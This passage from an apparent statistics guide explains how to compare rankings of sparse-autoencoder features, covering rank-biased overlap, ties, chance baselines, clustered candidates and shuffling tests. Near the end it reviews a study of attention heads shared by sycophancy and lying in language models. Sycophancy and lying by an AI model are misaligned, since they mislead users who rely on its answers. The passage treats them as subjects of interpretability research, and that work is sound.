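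The extrapolated score is a single estimate between the bounds. It assumes that agreement stays at its value at depth k, which adds p^k × A_k to the truncated sum. Corsi and Urbano describe it as the version that researchers typically report. Identical lists score 1 at any length, while the other two versions approach 1 only as the lists get longer:

| Length of two identical lists, p = 0.9 | Truncated sum | Lower bound | Extrapolated |
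|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) report the truncated sum in *Don't Measure Once*, which compares the sources that four AI search engines cited when asked the same questions day after day. They describe it as a minimum bound and give its value as 0.41 for identical five-item lists. It is a valid lower bound, but looser than Webber and colleagues'.

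The choice affects one of their conclusions. Across four subject areas, the average Jaccard overlap between consecutive days was 0.34 to 0.42 and the average RBO was 0.21 to 0.26. Schulte and colleagues take the lower RBO as a sign that the order of the sources changes as well as the set, but a truncated sum on short lists would be lower than Jaccard even if the order never changed. For consumer electronics, the Jaccard of 0.336 corresponds to a shared fraction of about one half. If each list held five sources and agreement were one half at every depth, the truncated RBO would be 0.5 × 0.41 = 0.205, close to the 0.206 they measured. Their lists vary in length, so the match may be partly luck, but the gap between the two averages is not evidence about order.

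Clarke and colleagues sum rank-biased overlap to depth 1,000. If one ranking is much shorter than that, their formula gives Webber and colleagues' lower bound, because the number of shared items stops growing while the depth in the denominator keeps increasing.

For top-50 lists at p = 0.9, depths below the cut carry half a percent of the weight, so the three versions give nearly the same value. At p = 0.98 those depths carry 36 percent, and the versions can differ more. A researcher who ranked a pool of SAE features usually has a score for every candidate and can avoid this problem by comparing the complete rankings. *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings* provides reference implementations of RBO and related measures. Some of these handle unordered sets, which helps when another study has published its features without their order.

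### Tied features

Complete rankings of SAE features usually contain large ties. Coarse scores produce some of them, and often many features never fire on the relevant texts and so score exactly zero. RBO requires an order, so software that doesn't handle ties has to order the tied features arbitrarily.

Corsi and Urbano set out three ways to build ties into the agreement itself. They differ in what they take a tie to mean.

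The w-variant, which follows Webber and colleagues, treats tied items as equal and gives them all the top rank of their group, as in sports rankings. Once the comparison reaches that rank, the whole group counts as present. Agreement is then twice the number of shared items divided by the combined number of items present on the two lists.

The a-variant treats a tie as missing information about a true order, and its agreement is the average over every way to break the ties. This average can be computed without listing the orderings. If a tied group occupies ranks t to b, then at depth d within that range each member is present in a fraction (d − t + 1)/(b − t + 1) of the orderings. The agreement at depth d is the product of an item's fractions in the two rankings, summed over all items and divided by d.

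The b-variant uses the same sum of products but divides it by √(Σx²) × √(Σy²), where x and y are the items' fractions in the two rankings. This corrects for the information lost to ties, so a ranking always scores 1 against itself.

Suppose both runs rank feature 1 first and tie features 2, 3 and 4 behind it. At depth 2, feature 1 has a fraction of 1 and the others have 1/3 each. The a-variant gives an agreement of (1 + 3 × 1/9)/2 = 0.67, and the other two give 1. The a-variant is lower because, if the tied features have a true order, two independent guesses at which one is second match only a third of the time.

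Corsi and Urbano recommend the w-variant for ties that represent equality and the a-variant for ties that represent uncertainty, or the b-variant to correct for lost information in the latter case. They advise against breaking ties by an identifier, which inflates the score, and against a single random tie-break, which adds noise. The w-variant can be very misleading about the top of the ranking when the tied attributions are exactly zero, even though these ties look like equality because the features had no effect in either run.

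Take two runs over the pool of 1,000 candidates. In each, ten features have nonzero scores and 990 have a score of zero, and the two sets of ten have no feature in common. Nothing of interest has replicated. At p = 0.9, the different treatments of ties give:

| Treatment of the 990 zeros | RBO |
|---|---|
| a-variant (average over random tie-breaks) | 0.005 |
| b-variant | 0.01 |
| Lower feature numbers first, if the 20 nonzero features have high numbers | 0.14 |
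| w-variant | 0.35 |

The w-variant gives 0.35 because both rankings include the whole pool at depth 11, which raises agreement from 0 to 1. This score reflects the runs' agreement that 980 features are irrelevant. The a-variant is safer for judging whether two runs found the same important features, whatever the zeros mean.

Corsi and Urbano compared 9,256 pairs of rankings from a web search competition and found that the treatment of ties changed the score by more than 0.01 in about 12 percent of them. They also generated 100,000 pairs of rankings of 1,000 items, cut them to between 10 and 100 items, and tied about half the items on average. The score changed by more than 0.01 in about 70 percent of these simulated pairs. The simulated rankings are closer to SAE features in pool size and number of ties, although their ties were placed at random and did not collect at zero.

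### The value for two random rankings

Under the uniform null, the two runs rank the N candidates in independent, uniformly random orders. The first d places of the two rankings share d²/N features on average, by the same argument as for two random top-k lists, so expected agreement at depth d is d/N. At depth N both rankings contain every candidate, so agreement is 1, and the extrapolated form holds it at 1 for all greater depths.

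Let D be the depth at which the reader stops. The expected RBO is then the average of min(D, N), divided by N. To find that average, add up the probabilities that the reader gets past rank 0, rank 1, and so on up to rank N − 1. These are 1, p, p² and so on up to p^(N−1), and their sum is (1 − p^N)/(1 − p). So

expected RBO = (1 − p^N) / (N(1 − p))

At p = 0.9, the expected value under random ranking is 0.01 for 1,000 candidates, 0.04 for 250 and 0.65 for 10. When the number of candidates N is much larger than the average stopping depth, p^N is negligible and the expected value is approximately that depth divided by N.

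The formula assumes the extrapolated form of RBO. If the sum stops at depth N, the expected value is lower by p^N, which is negligible for 250 candidates but reduces 0.65 to 0.30 for ten. The truncated score for two identical rankings of ten candidates is also 0.65, so an RBO of 0.65 can mean perfect agreement or chance-level agreement, depending on the version.

For top-k lists from a larger pool, the same derivation with extrapolation from depth k gives

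expected RBO = (1 − p^k) / (N(1 − p))

For top-10 lists from 250 candidates at p = 0.9, chance is 0.026.

The chance correction in Kuncheva's index also works for RBO, whose maximum is 1. An RBO of 0.80 between complete rankings of ten candidates becomes (0.80 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) = 0.43. With 250 candidates, the same RBO becomes 0.79.

A single score can fall far from the expected value. For 250 candidates at p = 0.9, the standard deviation is also about 0.04, as large as the mean. The scores are skewed because one match near the top adds so much. Two random rankings put the same feature first in one of every 250 pairs on average, and that match alone contributes 0.256, more than six times the expected score. RBO has no simple counterpart to the hypergeometric tail, but shuffling the candidates a few thousand times and recomputing the score each time gives a p-value for any N, p and treatment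 of ties.

#### When p depends on the number of candidates

A researcher might set p = 1 − 1/N so that the average reader reaches the bottom of the ranking. Then N(1 − p) = 1, and the expected RBO is

1 − (1 − 1/N)^N

With p = 1 − 1/N, the expected rank-biased overlap between two random rankings of the same N candidates is 0.66 for N = 8, 0.65 for N = 10 and 0.64 for N = 16. It approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, as N grows, so two random rankings of a thousand features would still score about 0.63 on average.

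The minimum RBO is also high. No pair of rankings can score below p^N, because the final term contributes that much whatever their order. For ten candidates, the lowest possible RBO is 0.51, which occurs when one ranking is the exact reverse of the other. The chance value is less than a third of the way from 0.51 to 1.

A researcher may care about the whole order of ten candidates. With 1,000 SAE features, however, p would be 0.999 and half of all readers would continue past about rank 690, so the score would mostly depend on the order of features that are unimportant in both runs.

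### A null for noisy copies of one ranking

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets p this way. SHAP explains a prediction by giving each input a score based on its Shapley value, the average change in the prediction when that input joins a subset of the others. The features here are columns in a table, such as a loan applicant's savings or credit history. To represent an absent input, SHAP fills in values from a background sample, here usually 100 rows of the training data. A new sample changes the scores and can change the ranking, even though the model and its prediction stay the same.

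Hwang and colleagues ran the explanation five times for each case, which gives ten pairs of rankings. They used four datasets with 8, 8, 10 and 16 inputs. Their RBO sums agreement to the last rank and then adds p^N. This is the extrapolated form, so the chance formula above applies. They report the distance 1 − RBO, which would average 0.34 to 0.36 for unrelated rankings.

Hwang and colleagues use a Mallows model as their baseline instead of the uniform null. In this model, each run's ranking is a noisy copy of a common order. The probability of a ranking is proportional to q^t, where t is the number of pairs of inputs in the opposite order from the common one. At q = 0 every run reproduces the common order, and as q approaches 1 the model approaches the uniform null. They use q values of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, after finding that 0.4 roughly matched the variability in their data. For ten inputs,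 which form 45 pairs, these values put an average of 3.5 to 7.3 pairs out of order, compared with 22.5 for a random shuffle.

An RBO above the uniform null is evidence that the runs agree on something, while an RBO below the Mallows null means that they differ by more than a modest amount of noise would explain. The same pair of rankings can have an RBO well above the uniform null and still below the Mallows null.

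#### What the study found

Hwang and colleagues simulated 20,000 pairs of rankings at each of the three values of q, averaged the distances for each value, and used the lowest average as their threshold. They then calculated the share of real pairs whose distance exceeded it. The rankings were less stable than the scores, which are usually compared by the straight-line distance between two sets. Hardly any pairs exceeded a separate threshold for that distance, based on random scores. With random background samples, the rankings were least stable on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset with ten inputs and 9,000 test cases. There, 23 to 42 percent of pairs exceeded the RBO threshold for three of the five types of model. For the FT-Transformer neural network, 49 percent exceeded the threshold for the Jaccard distance between top-3 sets, compared with 24 to 30 percent on the other datasets.

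These percentages are easy to misread because the threshold is an average, and many pairs drawn from the Mallows model lie above it. On German Credit, which has 16 inputs, the top-3 threshold is 0.298. The Jaccard distance between two sets of three can only be 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1, so any change in the set exceeds the threshold, as Hwang and colleagues point out. For the simulated distances to average 0.298, between 30 and 60 percent of the simulated pairs must have different top-3 sets. The observed figure for FT-Transformer was 28 percent, so its top-3 sets changed less often than expected under the least noisy version of the null. The 49 percent on Give Me Some Credit is inside the range if the threshold there is similar.

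Hwang and colleagues also computed, for each case, the share of simulated sets of five rankings that disagreed at least as much as the five real ones. In the median German Credit case the share was 0.68, so most simulated sets were no more consistent than the real rankings. For one applicant, whom the model had rejected with 94 percent confidence, the share was 0.002, and two of the five explanations had no input in common among their top three. Comparing each case with the whole simulated distribution shows that the instability was severe in some cases and ordinary in most, which counting the cases above the simulated average would not show.

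Some of the results can be interpreted without a chance baseline. For FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the most important input differed between two runs in 43 percent of comparisons. Increasing the background sample from 100 rows to 1,600 reduced the share of pairs with different top-3 sets from 49 to 19 percent. Summarising the background by clustering made the runs far more consistent with each other, but 78 to 90 percent of the resulting top-3 sets on that dataset differed from those obtained with all the training data.

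The experiment closest to an SAE ranking used a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 inputs, and each explanation gave only ten of them a nonzero score. Hwang and colleagues did not apply the Mallows null there because so many inputs tied at zero. The average Jaccard overlap between the sets of ten was 0.34 to 0.36, almost twenty times the uniform chance value of 0.018, so the runs produced related sets. Yet the most important input differed in 34 to 38 percent of comparisons, which makes a single run a poor guide to which input mattered most.

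Another weakness of a Mallows null for SAE features is that, for a given q, it would make a swap between ranks 1 and 2 as likely as one between ranks 900 and 901. In real rankings, a large gap in scores can keep the top features in place while features with scores near zero swap often. The model also doesn't account for near-duplicate features that rise and fall together. A simulation that adds noise of a size estimated from the data to the measured scores would at least reproduce the gaps.

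## How clustered candidates distort overlap scores

Near-duplicate features can hide agreement between two runs or make two unrelated runs look alike. In the clustered version of the running example, the 1,000 candidates form 100 clusters of ten, and each run keeps 50 features. The effect on overlap depends on how the members of a cluster enter a list.

Clustering alone does not change the expected overlap of two independent runs. If candidate i enters the first list with probability pᵢ and the second with probability qᵢ, the expected number of shared features is the sum of pᵢqᵢ over all candidates. This is true even if candidates tend to be selected together within a run, because the expected value of a sum does not depend on whether its terms are independent. If each of 1,000 candidates has a 5 percent chance of selection in each run, two independent runs share 1,000 × 0.05² = 2.5 features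 on average.

### Substitution

Suppose both runs pick the same 50 clusters, and each run takes one random member from every cluster. The runs take the same member of a given cluster with probability 1/10, so they share 5 features on average and J is about 0.05, although the two lists have the same content.

Two runs that picked their 50 clusters independently would share 25 clusters and 2.5 features on average. Two runs that picked the same 50 clusters, and so found the same content, would share 5 features on average. The count has a standard deviation of 1.5 to 2.1, so a significance test will usually miss this difference. Under the uniform null, two runs must share at least six features to reach the 5 percent level, and runs with identical clusters do so only 38 percent of the time.

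Smaller clusters lower the overlap score less. If the candidates formed 500 pairs and both runs chose the same 50 pairs, they would share 25 features on average, for a J of about 0.33. The score also falls less if runs usually pick the same member of a cluster. If each run picks the same member of a ten-member cluster 70 percent of the time and the other nine equally often, the probability of a match rises from 10 to 50 percent.

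Bommert and Rahnenführer argue that a swap between nearly identical features should count as stable, because the selection procedure finds the same information each time. Most stability measures compare only identifiers, so the swap counts as a disagreement like any other. Sunny (2025), in *TangledFeatures*, gives a small example using distances between atoms in one molecule, many of which are strongly correlated. Over ten resamples of the data, the Kuncheva index of the top-k lists dropped sharply for elastic net, a penalised regression. Recursive elimination, which discards the weakest features step by step, often kept different redundant distances from one resample to the next. Sunny's method keeps one distance per correlated group before the final ranking, and its index stayed close to the maximum.

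Replacing each feature with its cluster recovers the agreement in the running example, raising J to 1. But it also makes the J expected by chance much higher. Two random sets of 50 clusters out of 100 share 25 on average, so J = 25/75 = 0.33 and lift can no longer exceed 3. The chance value also depends on how the random lists are drawn. Fifty features drawn at random from the 1,000 fall into about 40 different clusters, and two such lists have a cluster-level J of about 0.25.

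### Joint entry

Now suppose that clusters enter whole, so a top-50 list consists of five complete clusters. If each run picks its five at random, every feature still has a 5 percent chance of selection and the mean overlap is still 2.5. But the runs can only share 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 features. The number of shared clusters follows a hypergeometric distribution with 100 candidates and lists of five, which gives these exact probabilities:

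| Shared features | Unrelated candidates | Whole clusters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 77.0% |
| 10 or more | 0.009% | 23.0% |
| 20 or more | about 3 × 10⁻¹³% | 1.9% |
| Mean (standard deviation) | 2.5 (1.5) | 2.5 (4.8) |

About one in four pairs of random runs shares ten or more features, but the standard hypergeometric calculation predicts one in 11,000. A researcher who used its p-value would report overwhelming evidence of agreement between unrelated runs. Checking the mean overlap would not reveal the error, because the calculation predicts the mean correctly.

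When clusters of size g always enter a list whole, the variance of the shared count is larger than the hypergeometric variance by a factor of g(N − 1)/(N − g), or about ten here. The comparison is effectively between two lists of five items. Zero overlap also becomes less informative, because it is the ordinary result with whole clusters but would be slightly unusual if the candidates were unrelated.

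A misleading match becomes more likely as the number of runs grows. Five random runs form ten pairs, and the chance that at least one pair shares a whole cluster is 94 percent. If a study highlighted the best-agreeing pair from five such runs, that pair would almost always share ten features.

### Concentration

If some candidates have a better chance of selection than others in both runs, the mean itself rises. When the two runs have the same selection probabilities, the expected overlap is

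Σ pᵢ² = k²/N + Σ (pᵢ − k/N)²

The second term is zero only if all candidates are equally likely to be selected, so any shared preference raises the expected overlap above k²/N. The formula that Bommert and Rahnenführer use for chance overlap assumes equal probabilities, so it omits this term.

Such preferences can arise without any connection to the task. Suppose a researcher ranks features by the absolute difference in mean activation between two sets of texts, and no feature's true mean differs between the sets. The measured differences are then only noise, which is larger for features that fire often. A feature that fires on 1 percent of tokens has about ten times the noise of one that fires equally strongly on 0.01 percent. The frequent features will fill the top of the list in every run, whatever the texts are about.

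The table gives the expected overlap of two top-50 lists drawn from a dictionary of 32,768 features, 100 of which are favourites. The number of favourites in each list is fixed, but each run otherwise selects its features randomly and independently.

| Places filled by favourites | Expected shared features | J at that count | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (uniform null) | 0.08 | 0.0008 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.011 | 14 |
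| 25 | 6.3 | 0.067 | 88 |
| 40 | 16.0 | 0.19 | 250 |
| 50 | 25.0 | 0.33 | 437 |

If each run fills 40 places from the same 100 favoured features, each of these features has a 40 percent chance of selection in a given run, and their expected overlap is 100 × 0.4² = 16. The other 32,668 features add only 0.003. A lift of 250 can arise just because both runs select mostly from the same 0.3 percent of the dictionary, so it isn't strong evidence that they found the features for a task.

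Preferences can also reduce overlap. If one run uses prose and the other computer code, each run may favour features that rarely fire in the other. The sum of pᵢqᵢ can then fall below k²/N, and an overlap below chance would be a real effect of the different texts.

### The same effects on rank-biased overlap

How much a substitution lowers RBO depends on the rank at which it occurs. Suppose two long rankings are identical except that one feature in the first is replaced in the second by a near-duplicate, and each of the two features appears far down the other ranking. RBO then falls by the amount a shared feature at that rank would contribute, which at p = 0.9 is 0.256 at rank 1 but only 0.0001 at rank 50. The same replacement anywhere in the top 50 lowers the top-50 Jaccard score, J, from 1 to 0.96. If the near-duplicates instead hold ranks 1 and 2 in both runs but in opposite order, J is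 unchanged and RBO falls by 0.10.

If both runs rank the same clusters in the same order but each picks a random member of every cluster, each cluster has a 1 in 10 chance of producing a match. The expected RBO is therefore about 0.10, compared with 1 if the runs had picked identical features and 0.01 by chance with 1,000 candidates.

When the members of a cluster enter a list together, that chance value stays the same, but high scores become much more common. Suppose each run ranks the clusters in random order, and the ten members of each cluster take consecutive ranks, also in random order. The two runs then start with the same cluster in 1 of 100 pairs, and RBO for those pairs averages about 0.51. Under the uniform null, the two runs share the same top feature in only 1 of 1,000 pairs, and that match adds half as much to RBO.

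If the same 100 features always fill the first 100 places of a 32,768-feature ranking, in a new random order each time, the rankings overlap as if the pool held only 100 candidates. Expected RBO is 0.10, compared with 0.0003 under the uniform null.

### Selection among correlated predictors

Some selection methods produce substitution by design. The best-studied is the lasso, a regression that penalises the total size of its coefficients and sets many of them to zero. As the penalty weakens, features enter the model one at a time. When two features carry almost the same information, the first to enter explains nearly everything the second could, so the second adds little and tends to be left out.

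In *Cluster Stability Selection*, Faletto and Bien (2022) consider a simple case where an outcome depends on a hidden variable and on an observed feature with a slightly smaller effect. The researcher has two equally good proxies for the hidden variable, each equal to it plus a little noise. Faletto and Bien prove that, for large samples, the lasso first selects one of the two proxies, each with probability close to 1/2, and then selects the weaker feature.

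Repeating the selection does not fix the ranking. Stability selection runs the lasso on many random halves of the data and ranks features by how often the lasso selects them. In this setting, the weaker feature's selection rate approaches 1 and each proxy's approaches 1/2, so the weaker feature ranks first, even though either proxy alone would predict the outcome better. Faletto and Bien call this vote splitting.

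The theorem's conditions are narrow. It requires Gaussian data, noise in the proxies that shrinks as the sample grows, and a hidden variable whose effect is only slightly larger than the weaker feature's, since otherwise the lasso may select both proxies. If the unexplained part of the outcome has a variance of 1, it also requires at least about 59,000 observations. Faletto and Bien's simulation is better evidence that the problem occurs at ordinary sample sizes. With 200 observations and ten proxies each correlated at 0.9 with the hidden variable, the proxies were selected less often than many of the weaker features.

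Their remedy, cluster stability selection, counts how often the lasso selects at least one member of a cluster. Given enough data, the pair of proxies has an expected selection rate at least as high as the weaker feature's. The researcher has to supply the clusters. Large clusters are also more likely to be selected by chance. A random list of 50 from 1,000 candidates includes any given feature 5 percent of the time, but includes at least one member of a given ten-feature cluster 40 percent of the time. Rates for clusters of different sizes therefore need different baselines.

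#### Features scored one at a time

Practitioners usually score each SAE feature separately, as Guo and colleagues describe, so a high score for one feature does not lower the score of its near-duplicate. Most SAE rankings therefore do not work like the lasso. The lasso result applies more directly when a researcher fits a sparse regression to all the features together.

When two near-duplicates are scored separately, how often they make the list together depends on how correlated the noise in their scores is. Suppose both have a true score exactly at the cutoff, and their measured scores have normally distributed noise with correlation r. The probability that exactly one of them makes the list is arccos(r)/π, which is 50 percent for r = 0, 14 percent for r = 0.9 and 4.5 percent for r = 0.99. Features that fire on the same tokens with similar strength have highly correlated noise, so they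 mostly enter or miss the list together.

Substitution is more likely among related features that fire on different tokens, as in feature absorption. A sample with many uses of "short" raises the score of the "short" feature and may lower that of the general "starts with S" feature, which would make r negative. At r = −0.5, exactly one of the two features enters the list 67 percent of the time. The same SAE may therefore show joint entry in some clusters and substitution in others.

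### The attribution impossibility

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, make a broader claim about models trained on correlated input features. They argue that no ranking of the inputs by importance can have all of these properties:

- **Faithful:** if a model gives feature j a higher importance score than feature k, the ranking for that model puts j above k.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
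- **Complete:** the ranking decides the order of every pair, without ties.

The proof assumes that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, at least one model scores j higher and at least one scores k higher. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. A complete ranking must put one of the two first, for example j. A stable ranking must then put j first for every model, including any that score k higher, and for those models the ranking is not faithful.

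The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the features have the Rashomon property. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, but this cannot show that a particular set of features has the property. They derive the property from symmetry. If exchanging two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged and the training procedure has no built-in preference between them, each order should occur in half of the models. They list zero correlation as one of the few ways to avoid the result, but the symmetry argument never uses correlation, so two independent features of equal importance would also switch order between models.

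The theorem also doesn't measure severity. One reversal among a million models is enough for the impossibility to hold, although a ranking that fails once in a million cases would be stable in practice.

#### How often the order changes

Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models on a breast cancer dataset and ranked the features by SHAP. Two size measures with a correlation of 0.98 swapped order in 48 percent of comparisons between models, close to the maximum of 50 percent. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2 percent. None of the three correlated pairs in a Lending Club loan dataset was unstable. Instability therefore depends on similar importance as well as correlation, and the paper's summary claim that ranking collinear pairs "reduces to a coin flip" is too strong.

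Its survey of 77 public datasets found unstable rankings in 68 percent of them. A dataset counted as unstable if any correlated pair changed order in more than 10 percent of models, a criterion that is easier to meet when there are many pairs. The share of unstable datasets was 35 percent among those with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent among the rest. The survey shows that unstable pairs are common, but it doesn't show that most of a typical ranking is unreliable.

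Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the scores over many models and reporting a tie where the average does not separate two features. This gives up completeness. For the breast cancer pair above, the disagreement rate was still 30 percent with averages over 25 models and fell to zero with 50. The zero is probably an artefact, because the study had only 50 models and averaging all of them leaves nothing to compare. This pair needs about 120 models according to the paper's formula.

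#### How much of this applies to SAE features

If two runs use the same language model and the same SAE, they differ only in the sample of text. Each feature then has a fixed average score over the distribution of texts, and even near-duplicates rarely have exactly the same average. More text reduces the noise, and with enough of it both runs will rank the features in the same order. The theorem therefore does not permanently limit agreement within one SAE, though the amount of text needed may be impractical, since halving the gap between two features' averages quadruples it. The order of two near-duplicates affects Jaccard only when the cutoff falls between them.

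Retraining the language model or the SAE is closer to the setting of the theorem, but there is little evidence from such retraining. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, DistilBERT, from five seeds and ranked the words of test sentences by the attention they received. Among adjacent pairs, 14.5 percent were unstable. A pair exceeds the 10 percent threshold if even one of the five seeds reverses its order, so the other 85.5 percent had the same order every time. Caraker and colleagues call this result preliminary and note that attention weights lack properties that their quantitative results rely on.

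The theorem also assumes that features j and k exist in every model, but a separately trained SAE may have no counterpart to either. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the features that rarely reappeared in other runs still pointed into similar regions of activation space. A classifier trained to recognise them by their decoder directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another. The paper's explanation is that each run divides the same region into different features.

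This kind of substitution replaces one whole set of features with another, and no single pair need be similar. For example, one run might learn four perpendicular directions, and another might learn four combinations of them, with coordinates (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 and (1, −1, −1, 1)/2. Both sets span the same four-dimensional space, but every cosine similarity between them is 0.5 or −0.5, below the paper's threshold of 0.7 for a match. Clusters built from similar pairs would miss the relationship. Bommert and Rahnenführer note that such a swap between equivalent sets counted as unstable under every stability measure that existed at the time.

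However, a shared region is weaker evidence of agreement than shared near-duplicates. The rarely recurring features effectively filled about 60 percent of the dimensions of activation space, compared with 80 percent for features that almost always recurred. Many sets of features with quite different meanings could fit in a region that large.

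## Chance baselines that keep the structure of the candidates

A chance baseline should keep everything that affects overlap except the agreement the researcher wants to test. The uniform null keeps only the pool size and list lengths. But candidates also belong to different layers, fire at different rates and form clusters, and any of these can change the overlap between unrelated lists. A researcher can keep this structure by shuffling candidates only within groups, or by repeating the whole procedure in a setting without the signal.

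### Shuffling within groups

A restricted permutation leaves one list as it is and replaces each item on the other with a random candidate from the same group, without repeats. Thousands of such shuffles give a null distribution for the overlap. If group g has N_g candidates and the two lists contain a_g and b_g of them, the expected overlap is

Σ a_g × b_g / N_g

With a single group, this is the uniform value.

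When the groups are layers, the shuffle preserves how many items each list takes from each layer but randomizes which ones. In a model with 26 layers of eight attention heads (the components that move information between tokens), two random lists of 15 heads share 1.1 heads on average. If both lists take five heads from each of the same three layers, the expected overlap under the within-layer shuffle is 3 × 25/8 ≈ 9.4.

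Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, use layer-matched random sets to check a steering experiment. They suppress features related to one answer, such as Indianapolis, and amplify features related to another, such as Saint Paul. The labelled features redirected the model in 72.8 percent of pairs of US states, compared with 0.7 percent for random sets with the same number of features in each layer. The random sets exclude all the labelled features. That exclusion would invalidate an overlap test, because a random list that cannot contain items from the first list always has zero overlap with it.

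For SAE features, the groups can be bands of firing frequency. In the earlier example with 32,768 features, each list drew 40 of its 50 entries from the same 100 features, which gave an expected overlap of 16, compared with 0.08 under the uniform null. If those 100 features form one band and the rest form another, the shuffle also gives 16, so the expected overlap no longer exceeds the baseline. Wide bands mix rare features with common ones. If every band held only one feature, there would be nothing to shuffle, so the null would reproduce the observed overlap exactly and no result could be significant.

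Clustered features can be shuffled in two ways. The first moves whole clusters, swapping only those of equal size, which preserves the tendency of a cluster's members to enter a list together. In the running example with five whole clusters per list, this shuffle gives an overlap of ten or more features 23 percent of the time, the correct figure for unrelated runs. The second shuffles members within their clusters, which keeps the clusters that each run found and tests whether the runs tend to pick the same members. Two runs that pick one random member from each of the same 50 clusters share five features on average, and the second shuffle also gives five.

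A shuffle preserves only the structure used to define the groups. Grouping by both layer and frequency band preserves more, but the groups soon become too small to shuffle.

### Repeating the procedure without the signal

Label shuffling doesn't require the researcher to specify the structure in advance. Suppose a run ranks features by the difference in mean activation between positive and negative reviews. The researcher shuffles the labels among the reviews, recalculates every feature's difference and keeps the new top k. Doing this for both runs gives one draw from the null distribution. Shuffling preserves firing rates, correlations between features, ties and the rule for breaking them, but removes any relation between the labels and the text. The model doesn't have to run again, because the activations stay the same.

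The researcher should shuffle labels between whole reviews, since tokens from the same review are not independent. For matched prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", the researcher can swap the labels within randomly chosen pairs. If both runs use the same reviews, each shuffle should be applied to both runs, so that the null includes the noise the runs share.

An overlap above this null shows that both runs respond to some difference between the two sets of texts, but that difference may not be the concept the labels name. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, inserting a few associated words into ordinary text activated 45 to 90 percent of supposed reasoning features, depending on the configuration. Features for words such as "wait" could pass a label-shuffling test in every run.

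A stricter baseline uses lists from an unrelated task. The researcher keeps the model, the scoring method and, as far as possible, the form of the prompts, but changes what the task requires. The baseline then includes overlap from components that tend to score high in general and from components that contribute to both tasks, so overlap above the baseline measures how specific the agreement is to the original task. The researcher needs several unrelated tasks to show how much the baseline varies.

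Researchers can test whether the agreement depends on training by comparing two runs on a model with random weights. If the procedure uses an SAE, they train a new one on that model. This baseline keeps the architecture, the text and the scoring method but removes everything the model learned. Birardi and Paulo cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues, which found that SAE features can get similar interpretability scores in trained and untrained models. Random weights still pass on information about which word is present, so two runs on an untrained model could agree for reasons other than chance. If runs on the trained model overlap by the same amount, that shows only that the agreement does not depend on training.

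### Heads shared by sycophancy and lying

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, uses both a within-layer shuffle and unrelated tasks as baselines. Pandey tests whether the same attention heads matter when a model agrees with a user's false belief (sycophancy) and when it judges whether a statement is true, which Pandey calls factual lying. For each task, Pandey compares prompts with right and wrong answers to trivia questions, and scores each head by the size of the difference between its average outputs on the two kinds of prompt. The two tasks use different questions.

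Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, and Pandey keeps the top 15 for each task. The two lists share 13 heads, for a Jaccard overlap of 0.76. The expected overlap under the uniform null is 15²/208 = 1.08 heads, so the observed overlap is 12 times chance, close to the maximum of 13.9 times for identical lists.

The overlap might arise only because both tasks rely on the same layers, so Pandey also shuffled the heads within each layer. For Gemma-2-2B and seven other models, the p-value was below 1 in 10,000, the smallest value that 10,000 shuffles can resolve. Shared layers therefore can't be the whole explanation, but Pandey does not report the average overlap of the shuffled lists, which can't be worked out from the p-value.

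If the 13 shared heads lay in 13 different layers, and the unshared heads lay in other layers, the shuffled lists would share 13/8 = 1.6 heads on average. If both lists instead took four, four, four and three heads from the same four layers, the shuffled lists would share 7.1 on average, and 13 or more with a probability of 0.00009. Both cases fit the reported p-value, so the observed overlap could be eight times what the layers explain or less than twice as much. More shuffles would make the p-value more precise, but measuring the size of the excess requires the average of the shuffled overlaps.

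The unrelated tasks give a more useful comparison. Lists for sentiment and topic tasks overlapped at 4 to 7 times the uniform chance level, so an overlap of 12 times chance is 1.7 to 3 times as high as these controls. Pandey also replaced the lying task with other tasks on factual questions. The overlap stayed at 13 heads when the new task still required judging correctness and fell to 5 when it did not. This is good evidence that part of the agreement concerns correctness, although about a third to a half of the 13 shared heads could reflect general importance.

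Overlap was lower when the model was explicitly instructed to lie. In Gemma-2-2B, the top 15 heads for instructed lying and the top 15 for sycophancy had 6 in common. That is 5.5 times chance, which is within the range for unrelated tasks. The overlap alone doesn't support a shared mechanism for those two tasks in that model, though Pandey also reports causal tests.

A head with large output weights may score high on almost any comparison, and a within-layer shuffle does not preserve that tendency. Pandey also ranked heads by replacing each head's activation and measuring the change in the model's answer. Under this ranking, the two tasks shared 10 of their top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B but only 3 of 15 in Llama-3.1-8B, where the original scores had given an overlap of 21 of 32. Pandey reports the 3 of 15 overlap as 2.8 times chance, but this appears to use Gemma's pool of 208 heads. With Llama's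 1,024 heads, the ratio is 13.7.

Pandey also compared the top 100 SAE features for sycophancy with those for lying. The lists shared 21 to 41 features, which is 34 to 269 times the overlap expected under uniform chance. Ratios this large can occur because both lists draw mainly on features that fire often. Two random lists of 100 share about 24 features on average if both are drawn from the same 417. In Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy shared significantly more features with lying than with sentiment, which is more informative than the ratio to uniform chance.

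### The overlap of repeated runs

A null gives the lower reference for an overlap. The upper reference is the overlap between repeats of the same run on fresh samples of text. With a null value J₀ and a repeat-run value J₁, the position of an observed J between them is

(J − J₀) / (J₁ − J₀)

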